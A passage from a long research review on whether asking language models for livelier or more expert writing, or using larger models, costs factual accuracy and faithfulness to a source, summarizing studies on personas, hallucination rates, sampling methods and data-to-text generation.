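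But the expert voice may not be what lowered accuracy. On social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the persona had only made the model less able to recall facts, it should have done no worse than chance, so the persona may have stopped it from giving its answers in the expected form. Changing the prompt without adding a persona also had an effect. Removing Llama's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points. In the Qwen2.5 model, an average over all twelve personas reduced accuracy more than the matching expert did. Testing whether the expert voice is the cause would require comparing it with an equally long preface unrelated to style or expertise.

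The researchers found a way to avoid this loss of accuracy. Their method, PRISM, has the model answer practice questions with and without a persona and pick the better answer to each. It then trains a small add-on to imitate the persona's answers where the model preferred them, and a switch that turns the add-on on or off for each question. With PRISM, Qwen2.5's average score on MT-Bench rose from 7.56 to 7.76 and its writing score from 7.20 to 7.65, while its exam accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

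This supports the view that the loss of accuracy depends on the method, but only for users whose requests each need either good prose or correct facts, not both. PRISM preserves exam accuracy mainly by leaving the add-on off for about 94% of exam questions. A lively history of the Vasa needs good prose and correct facts in the same sentence, and PRISM can't separate them because it decides whether to use the add-on only once per request.

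### Depth, clarity and accuracy in the same answers

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, came closer to the ideal experiment, because they scored quality and accuracy on the same texts. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each one four times: with no role, with a general instruction to be an expert, and with a detailed role that a program had chosen from a list of 38 in one of two ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them:

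| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 |
| Detailed role, chosen by text similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 |
| Detailed role, chosen by a model from a shortlist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.00 |

The general instruction made the answers deeper without any visible loss of accuracy. The detailed roles added a little more depth but lowered accuracy by 0.05 to 0.07 points, roughly a sixth to a quarter of what they gained in depth. Readability fell more clearly. The main tradeoff was therefore between two kinds of quality, depth and readability, and averaging them would have made the roles appear to have almost no effect.

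Whether the roles helped depended on the question. When it asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers written in a role that a model had picked had the best average score across all six criteria, which also included relevance and safety. When it asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, answers without a role scored best. An account of the Vasa is closer to an explanation, so an expert persona might well make it worse to read.

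The detailed roles also produced much longer answers. If these contained more claims, accuracy should have fallen under the claim-count view, and it barely did. However, the judge gave each answer a single accuracy score. A long answer with two errors in forty claims is as precise as a short one with one error in twenty, but a judge could score the long one lower for having more errors or higher for being more thorough. A five-point scale is also too coarse to show the loss of two or three percentage points that Zhao and colleagues measured in longer biographies. These results make a large loss of accuracy unlikely for this model, but a small one could have gone undetected.

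### Book highlights that readers might prefer

A prompt can also make a text more appealing by giving the model more material to choose from. *A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End and Pipeline Approaches for Summarisation* (Same, Mahamood and Kamath, 2026) compares two systems that write short highlights about books, the kind of text an online shop might display. In the one-step system, the model writes the highlights from a book's description and reviews. In the staged system, other programs first discard unhelpful reviews and pick out the sentences relevant to a theme, and the model receives only those sentences. Both systems use the same six models and writing instructions.

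A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of highlights and separately checked each highlight against the book's full description and reviews. It chose the one-step system's highlight in 62.8% of the pairs where it picked a winner, but rated only 73.8% of that system's highlights fully faithful, against 77.4% for the staged system. The difference came from unsupported additions, which appeared in 13.9% of the one-step system's highlights and 10.1% of the staged system's. Contradictions of the source were about equally common in both.

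Both gaps depended on the topic:

| Topic | One-step system preferred | Faithful, one-step | Faithful, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as a book's subject or genre | 65.9% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Narrow, such as "novels set in Edinburgh" | 51.6% | 87.0% | 85.3% |

Same and colleagues call this a genuine tradeoff. The results for broad topics do look like one, since the judge preferred the one-step highlights more often and those highlights had more unsupported content. But the judge's preferences were mostly about content, not prose. It rated 78% of pairs equal in coherence and 62% equal in fluency and style. When it explained a preference, it usually cited how informative the highlight was or how well it had picked out the important points.

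The claim-count view predicts this result, although the study doesn't report the number of claims. The judge called a highlight unfaithful if it contained even one unsupported claim of any importance, so a highlight with more claims had more chances to fail. The judge may also have favoured longer texts, as the researchers point out. And some of the additions may have been true, such as a character's name that the model remembered from training, so the one-step highlights could have been just as accurate.

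### The cost of each kind of request

None of these experiments varied the style of a longer text while keeping the number of claims fixed. Only the exam questions in the persona study fixed the number of claims, by allowing one short answer each, and those answers have no style to rate.

| Request | Quality | Accuracy or faithfulness | Same texts? | Length or claims fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
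| More evidence (Hackenburg and colleagues) | More persuasive | 5 to 28 points lower | Yes | No, about three times as many claims |
| A personal story (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No more persuasive | Not compared separately | Yes | No |
| An expert persona (Hu and colleagues) | Writing better in one model of five | 1 to 22 points lower on exam questions | No | Yes, for the exam questions |
| An expert role (Xiao and colleagues) | Deeper but less clear | Almost unchanged | Yes | No, detailed roles gave longer answers |
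| More source material (Same and colleagues) | Preferred for broad topics | 6 points less faithful for broad topics | Yes | No |

The best-supported loss of accuracy comes from asking for more evidence. It is large and appeared in every model in the last persuasion experiment, and most of it probably occurs because the model makes more claims and the extra ones are obscure. A user who asks for "surprising facts" about the Vasa should expect more errors than one who asks for short sentences and strong verbs, although nobody has compared those two requests directly.

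The evidence on expert personas is mixed. Small models given a persona did worse on exam questions, possibly for reasons unrelated to style, while GPT-4o mini gave deeper answers with almost the same accuracy. Asking for brevity can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the question. The checking prompts in chain of verification make biographies more accurate, but their effect on the prose is unknown.

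It is still unclear whether asking a language model for a better story makes a factual text less accurate. The built-in tradeoff view and the claim-count view disagree most about vivid accounts that add no new facts, and there is no direct evidence about such accounts.

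## Does a larger model ease the tradeoff when it writes from memory?

A vivid account needs details, and a model that has stored too few true ones has to leave them out or make them up. A larger model can store more facts, so it should need to invent fewer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes three years of asking new models about Hackergame, a computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. The developers haven't disclosed either model's size, so size may not explain the improvement, but extra storage should have this kind of effect.

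That would lift the larger model's tradeoff curve, but it wouldn't necessarily flatten it, and nearly all the research on size measures accuracy alone.

### Room for more facts

Li cites estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year somewhere in the last 500 years takes about 9 bits, so storing it takes two to five parameters. Better training can pack a skill such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but not an arbitrary date, because the date can't be inferred from anything else the model has stored.

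Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models on them, with sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Some of the hardest questions required naming a little-cited computer scientist's research field and one real piece of their work. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size.

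General ability depends much less on size. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on a broad index of ability, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. If Li is right, the small model probably stores far fewer facts than the largest, which is about 60 times its size. It might write an equally good scene but have fewer true details to include.

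The extra storage seems to help especially with rare facts. *LUMOS* (2026) tested models on people and things that appear only once in their training data, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. A model with 7 billion parameters got 53.6% right, and one with 32 billion got 68.2%. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 38% and 58% of the answers. But the models could often recognise a rare fact among the options without being able to produce it reliably, as writing from memory requires.

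### Which details a larger model gets right

Smith and colleagues, who asked models for scholarly references, fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The two variables explain 60% of the variation across 16 models. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts interfere with one another. In their account, the model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. The signal grows as the fact is repeated in the training data, and the interference shrinks as the model grows.

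In the middle of the curve, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.22 higher, while having ten times as many publications on a topic raises the score by only about 0.08. So a model ten times larger can make up for a topic having about 1/600 as many publications.

The S shape means that size helps most with facts the model gets right about half the time. It helps less with facts that the model already knows well or hardly knows at all. The table applies such a curve to single facts. The starting points are invented, and the slope matches the 0.22 above:

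| Chance of getting it right | Small model | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 73% | 87% | 94% |
| Less-known detail | 27% | 48% | 69% |
| Obscure detail | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Gap, well-known to less-known | 46 points | 39 points | 25 points |
| Gap, well-known to obscure | 71 points | 83 points | 84 points |

A plain account of the Vasa might use well-known facts, while a vivid one adds details. A larger model loses less accuracy than a smaller one when it adds details that a few pages mention, such as the number of sails. It loses more when it adds details like the names of the foreign agents on the quay, because its plain account is more accurate than the smaller model's but its guesses at the names are still nearly always wrong. Better recall could therefore ease or worsen the tradeoff, depending on which details the user wants.

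### Guessing and abstaining

A model can also avoid an error by leaving out what it doesn't know, and larger models aren't reliably better at this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions to 36 models without access to search. The prompt told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The researchers then calculated two figures from the numbers of correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and unanswered (a) questions:

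accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. Among open models, larger ones had clearly higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B in its launch article for the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Llama did better than larger versions of Kimi K2 on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, because it guessed less.

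Jackson and colleagues note that their accuracy result agrees with Wei and colleagues' *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which also found that larger models were generally more accurate. The earlier study is closer to ordinary writing because it used LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, and checked individual facts with web searches.

The hallucination rate is easy to mistake for the share of a model's statements that are false. That share also depends on how much the model knows. The table gives the precision of five models' answers, c / (c + i), which ignores partly correct ones. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and those for Claude Fable 5.2 from the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 is approximate, since it comes from rounded scores:

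| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 87% |

Haiku had less than a third of GPT-5's hallucination rate, but the answers it gave were about as likely to be wrong. It guessed much less often but had also learned much less. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, but its answers were still more likely to be right because it had learned more. So a larger model can write more accurately even if it guesses just as often when it hasn't learned the answer.

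Fable 5.2's accuracy is about twice the best score of a year earlier, even though the new version of the test removed questions that had become too easy. The model's developer doesn't publish its size, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from scale. Li found that newer open models know no more than older ones of equal size. If the same is true of commercial models, this suggests that much of the improvement might come from scale.

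Models of very different sizes can have low hallucination rates. The lowest on the current test are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for the much smaller LFM3-1.7B. A small model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions, but that doesn't help it write a history of the Vasa. In the original test, a model that refused to answer anything would have come fourth of 36 on the index.

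*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that model size had almost no effect on how well models abstain from answering, averaged over many sets of questions. That average combines opposite patterns. Models that were better at ordinary mathematics problems were also better at abstaining when a problem had missing information. But on questions about events after their training data ended, the models that answered more ordinary questions correctly were worse at abstaining.

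Models are probably at their most cautious in these tests, at least where the prompt encourages them to admit ignorance. A request for a gripping story does not. In a story, a model abstains by leaving out a detail, and nobody has measured whether larger models do this more often.

### Larger models that write too much

Larger models may also make more errors in total, even when a larger share of their claims is true, because they write more. For example, a small model that makes 20 claims with 80% of them true makes four false claims, while a large model that makes 50 claims with 90% of them true makes five.

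Length can lower accuracy as well. On the 115 exam problems where Hakim found that small models did better than large ones, the large models' answers were 59% longer. He then gave the problems again to three small and four large models, with different instructions:

| Instruction | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Be brief | about 81% | 66.5% |
| Give only the answer | about 70% | 61.7% |

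When asked to be brief, the large models cut their typical answer from 197 tokens to 78. They were less accurate when they gave only an answer, so some explanation seems to have helped. On mathematics problems, brevity turned a 13-point lead for the small models into an 8-point lead for the large ones, though there were only 13 such problems.

Hakim suggests that the large models' overelaboration may come from post-training, because human raters tend to reward thorough answers. But the format of the answers may explain part of the result. The original multiple-choice prompt, unlike the brief one, didn't ask for the letter of an option, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter. On the yes/no reading problems, where the original prompt already specified the form of the answer, asking for brevity left the gap almost unchanged, at 24 points.

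The study doesn't measure writing quality. Large models also beat small ones on 715 other problems. But the study shows that a large model's usual answer can be much less accurate than the answer it could give, so differences between models of different sizes tested with one fixed prompt may reflect the prompt more than size.

### The cost of variety at five sizes

An older experiment is more informative about the tradeoff itself, because it changed how each model wrote and measured accuracy before and after. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Each model continued thousands of opening sentences, some true, such as one about the symptoms of lung cancer, and some false, such as "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol".

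The main measure of error was the share of named entities, such as people and places, that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. A true name counts as an error if the article doesn't mention it, but the measure agreed fairly well with an expert's judgements on 200 texts (a correlation of −0.77 with factuality). The researchers also measured how varied the texts were and how often they repeated themselves.

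Here are the results after true openings. One decoding rule always picked the most likely token and the other was top-p sampling with p set to 0.9:

| Parameters | Errors, most likely token | Errors, top-p | Added errors | Repetition, most likely token | Repetition, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 15.1 points | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| 357 million | 43.0% | 56.7% | 13.7 points | 45.2% | 0.6% |
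| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 12.5 points | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 12.5 points | 19.4% | 0.1% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 12.4 points | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Errors fell steeply with model size whichever way the models picked words, but the increase from sampling shrank much less. It dropped by about 2.5 points between the smallest model and the 1.3-billion-parameter model, then stayed the same as the models grew another 400 times larger. After false openings, sampling added 13.5, 14.0, 11.8, 15.2 and 12.5 points, with no clear trend.

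Other measures of the lost accuracy make scale look worse. Sampling increased the number of errors by 31% in the smallest model and by 60% in the largest. Lee and colleagues also measured the share of texts that Wikipedia directly supports. Sampling lowered this share from 8.4% to 0.9% in the smallest model and from 31.9% to 11.8% in the largest. The largest model lost nearly three times as many percentage points, although its share fell by a smaller fraction.

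Sampling made every model's text much more varied, by about the same amount, but it reduced repetition less in the largest model. The smallest model's text was so repetitive without sampling that almost any change would have improved it, while the largest model's had much less repetition to remove. If quality means freedom from repetition, sampling added about three times as many errors per point of improvement in the largest model as in the smallest, but if it means variety, sampling added slightly fewer.

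Neither measure captures whether a text is engaging, and these models were not post-trained to follow instructions. The experiment is still the closest thing to a test of whether larger models lose less factual accuracy when they write better, and in it scale helped at most slightly.

### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the cost directly. Their idea was that random choices do more harm late in a sentence than early on. "The king was" can continue in many true ways, but after "That day the king was in", few words will make the sentence true. Their method, *factual-nucleus sampling*, therefore lowers the p of top-p sampling with each token:

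p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the decay rate, and ω is a minimum for p that preserves some variety. p returns to its starting value at each full stop. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, p falls to 0.81 at the second token and 0.48 at the seventh, and reaches the minimum at the twelfth.

In the earlier example, the candidates for each gap had probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5%. If every word is one token, the gap in "Water ___ in through the gunports" is the second token, so the model can choose between "poured" and "rushed". The gap in "That day the king was in ___" is the seventh token, so the model can only choose "Prussia".

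The method uses a word's position as a rough guide to whether it carries a fact, and this can fail. If the model begins with "In", the place comes second, and the model could again choose Stockholm.

In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings lowered errors from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.9% from always picking the most likely token. The new method scored 0.55 for variety, compared with 0.88 for ordinary sampling and 0.05 for always picking the most likely token. Repetition rose to 7.1%. At the same level of variety, the method produced fewer errors than ordinary top-p did at any setting tested, so it eased the tradeoff without a larger model.

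Extra training on Wikipedia helped even more. The researchers put the article's title in front of every sentence, so that a sentence beginning with "He" still said who it was about, and trained the model only on the second half of each sentence. With ordinary top-p sampling afterwards, the two models changed as follows:

| Parameters | Errors before | Errors after | Variety before | Variety after |
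|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 31.6% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 18.3% | 0.90 | 0.68 |

After this training, the small model made slightly fewer errors than the untrained model 400 times its size, although Wikipedia directly supported less of its text. The large model gained less accuracy and lost three times as much variety. Lee and colleagues suspected a tradeoff between accuracy and variety in the large model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if scale made the two easier to combine.

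### When the prompt contains a falsehood

False prompts may also affect larger models more. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, false openings led to more errors than true ones, and with top-p sampling the difference grew from 4 points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest. The largest model still made far fewer errors after a false opening than the smallest did after a true one. The researchers suggest that a larger model understands the opening better and imitates it more closely. A larger model might also respond more strongly to a prompt that sounds like the start of a legend.

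Models that have learned to answer questions may react differently, because they can correct the prompt. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 questions about health, finance and law. Each question confidently stated a falsehood, with an opening such as "As we know", and a model judge checked whether the answer would lead a reader to see that the statement was false. The models tested were GPT-5 and five open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters.

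An 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had the best average score, 94.7% excluding meaningless responses, although it wasn't the largest model. Performance didn't rise in proportion to size, but the gap between basic and advanced questions was smaller in larger models. The S-shaped curve predicts this when accuracy on easy facts is near its maximum and accuracy on harder ones can still improve.

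Szelestey and colleagues also had a 30-billion-parameter model write long answers and found no significant relation between false information in the prompt and the factual accuracy of the answers. They tested only one model size, so it is unclear whether the pattern Lee and colleagues saw in 2022 holds for long answers from current models.

### More accurate, but not clearly a better trade

The results divide as follows:

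| Evidence | More accurate at a larger size? | Smaller loss per gain in quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts (Li; Smith and colleagues; *LUMOS*) | Yes | Not tested |
| Difficult questions (Jackson and colleagues) | Yes, but no reliable fall in the hallucination rate | Not tested |
| Abstention (*AbstentionBench*) | Almost no effect on average | Not tested |
| False premises (Szelestey and colleagues) | Unevenly | Not tested, though hard questions catch up with easy ones |
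| Exam problems (Hakim) | On most problems that separate the models | Not tested |
| Sampling for variety (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | Slightly at small sizes, then no further; worse on some measures |

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues add to the evidence that larger models are more accurate, but the 2025 experiment on intermediate layers found a tradeoff at every model size.

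A user who wants a lively history of the Vasa from memory should choose a larger model over a smaller one from the same family, because more of its details will probably be true. But there is little reason to expect that asking for extra drama will reduce accuracy less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

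## Does a larger model stay closer to the source it is given?

Language models often write from a table, article or record that the user supplies. Better recall is less of an advantage when the source already contains the facts, and it can do harm if the model replaces those facts with what it learned in training.

In a summary of the Military History Now article, for example, a small model that never learned the Vasa's death toll is unlikely to change the article's figure of 50. A larger model that has learned the museum's figure of 30 might write that instead, which would mislead readers about the article's figure. But a larger model may also be better at following a complicated source and less likely to mix up who did what.

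### Turning tables into sentences

In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) compared twelve models with 0.1 to 13 billion parameters from five families: BART, T5, OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets that pair data with a reference text, such as a restaurant's name and price range with a sentence describing it.

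They used six automatic measures, including these three:

- BLEU, for readability, counts the word sequences that a text shares with the reference.
- BERTScore, for informativeness, estimates how close the text is in meaning to the reference.
- BARTScore, for faithfulness, is the average probability per token that another model gives to the text after reading the data.

Comparing the smallest and largest model of each family on each collection gives 25 comparisons:

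| Measure | Higher in the largest model | Equal | Lower in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| BERTScore | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| BARTScore | 6 | 3 | 16 |

Mahapatra and Garain conclude that larger models write more readable and informative text but may be less faithful to their source. However, the drops in faithfulness were tiny. The largest was from 0.057 to 0.050, and all but three were 0.003 or less.

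BARTScore also falls when a text uses unexpected words, whether or not the text is wrong. If a model wrote that water "shouldered" its way through the Vasa's gunports, its score would probably drop even though the word adds no false claim. BLEU gives higher scores to text that resembles the reference, and some references add facts that aren't in the data. One calls a game "fun", though nothing in the table supports that. Fine-tuning on such examples teaches a model to embellish, and a larger model may learn to do this better.

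A follow-up reached nearly the opposite result, despite its title. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, tested 19 models from the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families on the same five collections. They used four measures designed to detect inconsistency with a source. Inconsistency generally fell as models grew, and "exponentially" describes the shape of the fall. The researchers fitted two curves, where x is the number of parameters (in billions, for the rates below):

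power law: f(x) = A·x^α + B

exponential: F(x) = C·e^(βx) + D

When α and β are negative, both curves fall toward a floor, B or D. On the exponential curve, each additional billion parameters removes the same share of the inconsistency above the floor. On the power-law curve, each doubling does. Here is an invented example with α = β = −1, in which both curves start 20 points above the floor:

| Parameters | Exponential | Power law |
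|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 |
| 2 billion | 7.4 | 10 |
| 4 billion | 1.0 | 5 |
| 8 billion | 0.02 | 2.5 |

If the exponential curve is right, adding parameters beyond a few billion brings almost no improvement, while the power law predicts that much larger models will keep improving.

Mahapatra and colleagues first checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit, and whether it fitted better than a flat line. They then compared the two curves with Vuong's test. For each data point, this takes the logarithm of the point's probability under one curve and subtracts the logarithm under the other. The test statistic combines these differences, d:

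V = √n × mean(d) / standard deviation(d)

If the curves fit equally well, V should be close to zero. A value far from zero favours one of them, but the researchers treated one as the better fit only at p < 0.005. The exponential curve was the better fit in most cases for OPT and Pythia, while for BLOOM both curves often failed the earlier check against a flat line. Most estimates of β were between −1.8 and −0.6, which means inconsistency fell steeply up to 3 or 4 billion parameters and then levelled off.

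The choice of curve is less certain than the p-value suggests. Each family has only five to eight models, each curve has three constants to fit, and Vuong's test assumes a large sample. The flat part of the curve is based on just five models, with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters.

Decoding may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. The follow-up's main results come from top-p sampling. On the restaurant and video-game data, inconsistency rose with model size when the models instead picked the most likely token or used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one. The 2024 study used beam search throughout. Most of its larger models were also at sizes where the follow-up's curve is nearly flat, so small changes in either direction are unsurprising.

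All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers fine-tuned them for the task, whereas most people now write a prompt instead. Neither study distinguishes between a model misreading the data and replacing it with what it learned in training. Newer work tests for the difference by giving models sources that contain deliberate errors.

### Correcting a source that is wrong

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, used two methods to replace the names of people, places and other things in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. In the first, a language model picked a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent a name inside a model and replaced the name with the word in the model's vocabulary closest to the result.

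They then asked eight models to summarise the texts, rephrase them "while preserving" their meaning, or answer questions about them. They counted a correction whenever the output contained the original name but not the altered one.

In summaries of the texts altered with noise, the correction rate rose from 1.9% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 2.8% at 3 billion and 4.8% at 8 billion. It was 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 5.4% for GPT-4o. These rates look low mainly because the summaries left out most of the altered names altogether, and a model can't correct a name it doesn't mention. Counting only the names that appeared in either form gives much higher rates:

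| Model | Summary, noise | Summary, plausible substitute | Rephrasing, noise | Rephrasing, plausible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3B | 13% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama 8B | 20% | 6% | 14% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 10% | 20% | 4% |

Larger models corrected the source more often, but the difference was large only for names altered with noise. That method can replace a name of several words with a single word that doesn't fit the sentence, so a model may treat the result as a typing error. The plausible substitutes are closer to the case of the 50 deaths, and model size had a modest effect on them.

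The pattern also has exceptions. o4-mini is presumably smaller than o1, but in summaries of the texts altered with noise, it corrected 7.7% of all the altered names, about twice as many as o1.

The results on questions were mixed. With plausible substitutes, GPT-4o chose the text's version in 67% of two-option questions, compared with 76% for GPT-4o mini. But when the models had to write the answer themselves, the smallest Llama gave the text's version 63% of the time, compared with 74% for the two larger ones, so a small model can depart from its source even when it hasn't learned a better answer.

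Much of the problem may be avoidable. When Li and colleagues told the models to use only the given text, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o made about half as many corrections in summaries of the texts altered with noise. This supports the view that the loss depends on the method, since a plain request for a summary doesn't specify whether to keep the source's mistakes.

### When the model can't see the whole source

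A model may rely more on its own knowledge when part of the source is missing. *When Less is More* (2026), by researchers at Baidu, Tsinghua University and two other universities, studies an extreme case. One model, the compressor, turns a text into vectors, one for every 4, 16 or 64 tokens. A second model, the decoder, must reproduce the text word for word from the vectors alone. The researchers trained compressors with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters and, in the main experiments, used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama as the decoder with all of them.

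They tested for two kinds of error. *Knowledge overwriting* means replacing a fact in the source with one the model finds more familiar, as when "blue-banded bee" becomes "honey bee". To measure it, they compressed texts containing deliberate falsehoods, such as that Einstein was born in France, and counted how often answers to questions still followed the text. *Semantic drift* means changing how things relate, as when "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". They measured it with questions about details such as who did what to whom.

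With one vector for every 16 tokens, the results were as follows:

| Compressor | Word overlap with the original (BLEU) | Correct on overwriting test | Correct on drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.83 | 82% | 80% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 67% | 66% |
| Llama 1B | 0.82 | 78% | 83% |
| Llama 3B | 0.81 | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 11B | 0.85 | 70% | 67% |
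| Llama 90B | 0.86 | 65% | 60% |

Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters were the most faithful to the source, and the largest did much worse. Word overlap doesn't show this difference, because changing one word can reverse a fact while leaving most word sequences intact.

The researchers looked for the cause in the vectors themselves. Their first measure, *effective rank*, shows how many directions the vectors really use:

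erank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Here p_i is direction i's share of the sum of the singular values, which measure how strongly the vectors extend in each direction. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

The second measure, *conditional entropy*, is the decoder's average uncertainty about the next token of the original, given the vectors and the correct text so far. It is 0 if the decoder assigns all the probability to one token, and 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two.

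Effective rank rose with compressor size, and large compressors had higher entropy than mid-sized ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that a large compressor stores a broader idea of the text, which leaves room for familiar alternatives such as the honey bee. Higher effective rank correlated with more overwriting, and higher entropy with more drift. The researchers also removed the weakest directions from the vectors, and moderate trimming improved fidelity, which is better evidence than the correlations that the extra breadth causes some of the loss of fidelity.

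Qwen3 32B did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model even with a decoder of its own size. A smaller decoder might still be unable to use a large compressor's vectors, but this is probably not the main cause. The training procedure may matter more. It was the same for all sizes, and the experiments with a different balance between the two training goals covered only the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models, so a different procedure might help the largest.

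Ordinary summarising is much easier because the model has the whole text in its prompt and can refer back to details such as "blue-banded". The study is a warning for people who compress long documents to save computation, but it is little evidence of how closely a large model would follow the article on the Vasa if it read the full text.

### Filling gaps in a narrative

Sometimes the source is incomplete, and the model has to invent text that fits. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences from news articles, Wikipedia articles and short stories, creating 9,142 gaps. They had 20 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters fill the gaps. GPT-4.1 mini rated the results from 1 to 5 for fluency, faithfulness to the surrounding text, coherence with both sides of the gap, narrative consistency and informativeness.

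Here are two of the families under moderately detailed instructions. The last column averages five automatic measures of similarity to the missing sentences:

| Model | Average rating | Similarity to the missing text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 3.99 | 0.337 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3.86 | 0.358 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.79 | 0.360 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 1.5B | 3.29 | 0.313 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 3.67 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 3.88 | 0.369 |
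| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 3.76 | 0.375 |

Larger models came slightly closer to what the original author had written, but their ratings didn't rise steadily with size. Gemma's ratings fell, while Llama's rose from 3.61 at 1 billion parameters to 3.93 at 8 billion and then dropped to 3.65 at 70 billion. The ratings combine faithfulness with four other qualities, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model was less faithful to the text.

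Hossain and colleagues also tried four reasoning prompts, but only on the ten largest models, because those with fewer than 7 billion parameters produced unusable text when they had to reason first. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average from 3.80 to 3.82, and asking about causes or the most plausible explanation helped even less. Asking the models to consider alternative events lowered the average to 3.65, perhaps because they strayed from the story. Overall, the reasoning prompts increased the number of highly rated completions for short stories but reduced it for news and Wikipedia articles, which are closer to factual writing.

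At least 99.5% of the completions with an average rating above 4 also scored above 4 for faithfulness, but faithfulness is one of the ratings in that average, so some overlap is expected. Under the same moderately detailed instructions, about 37% of the ten largest models' completions didn't average above 4, and those are the most likely to contain contradictions or unsupported claims.

### Current models summarising documents

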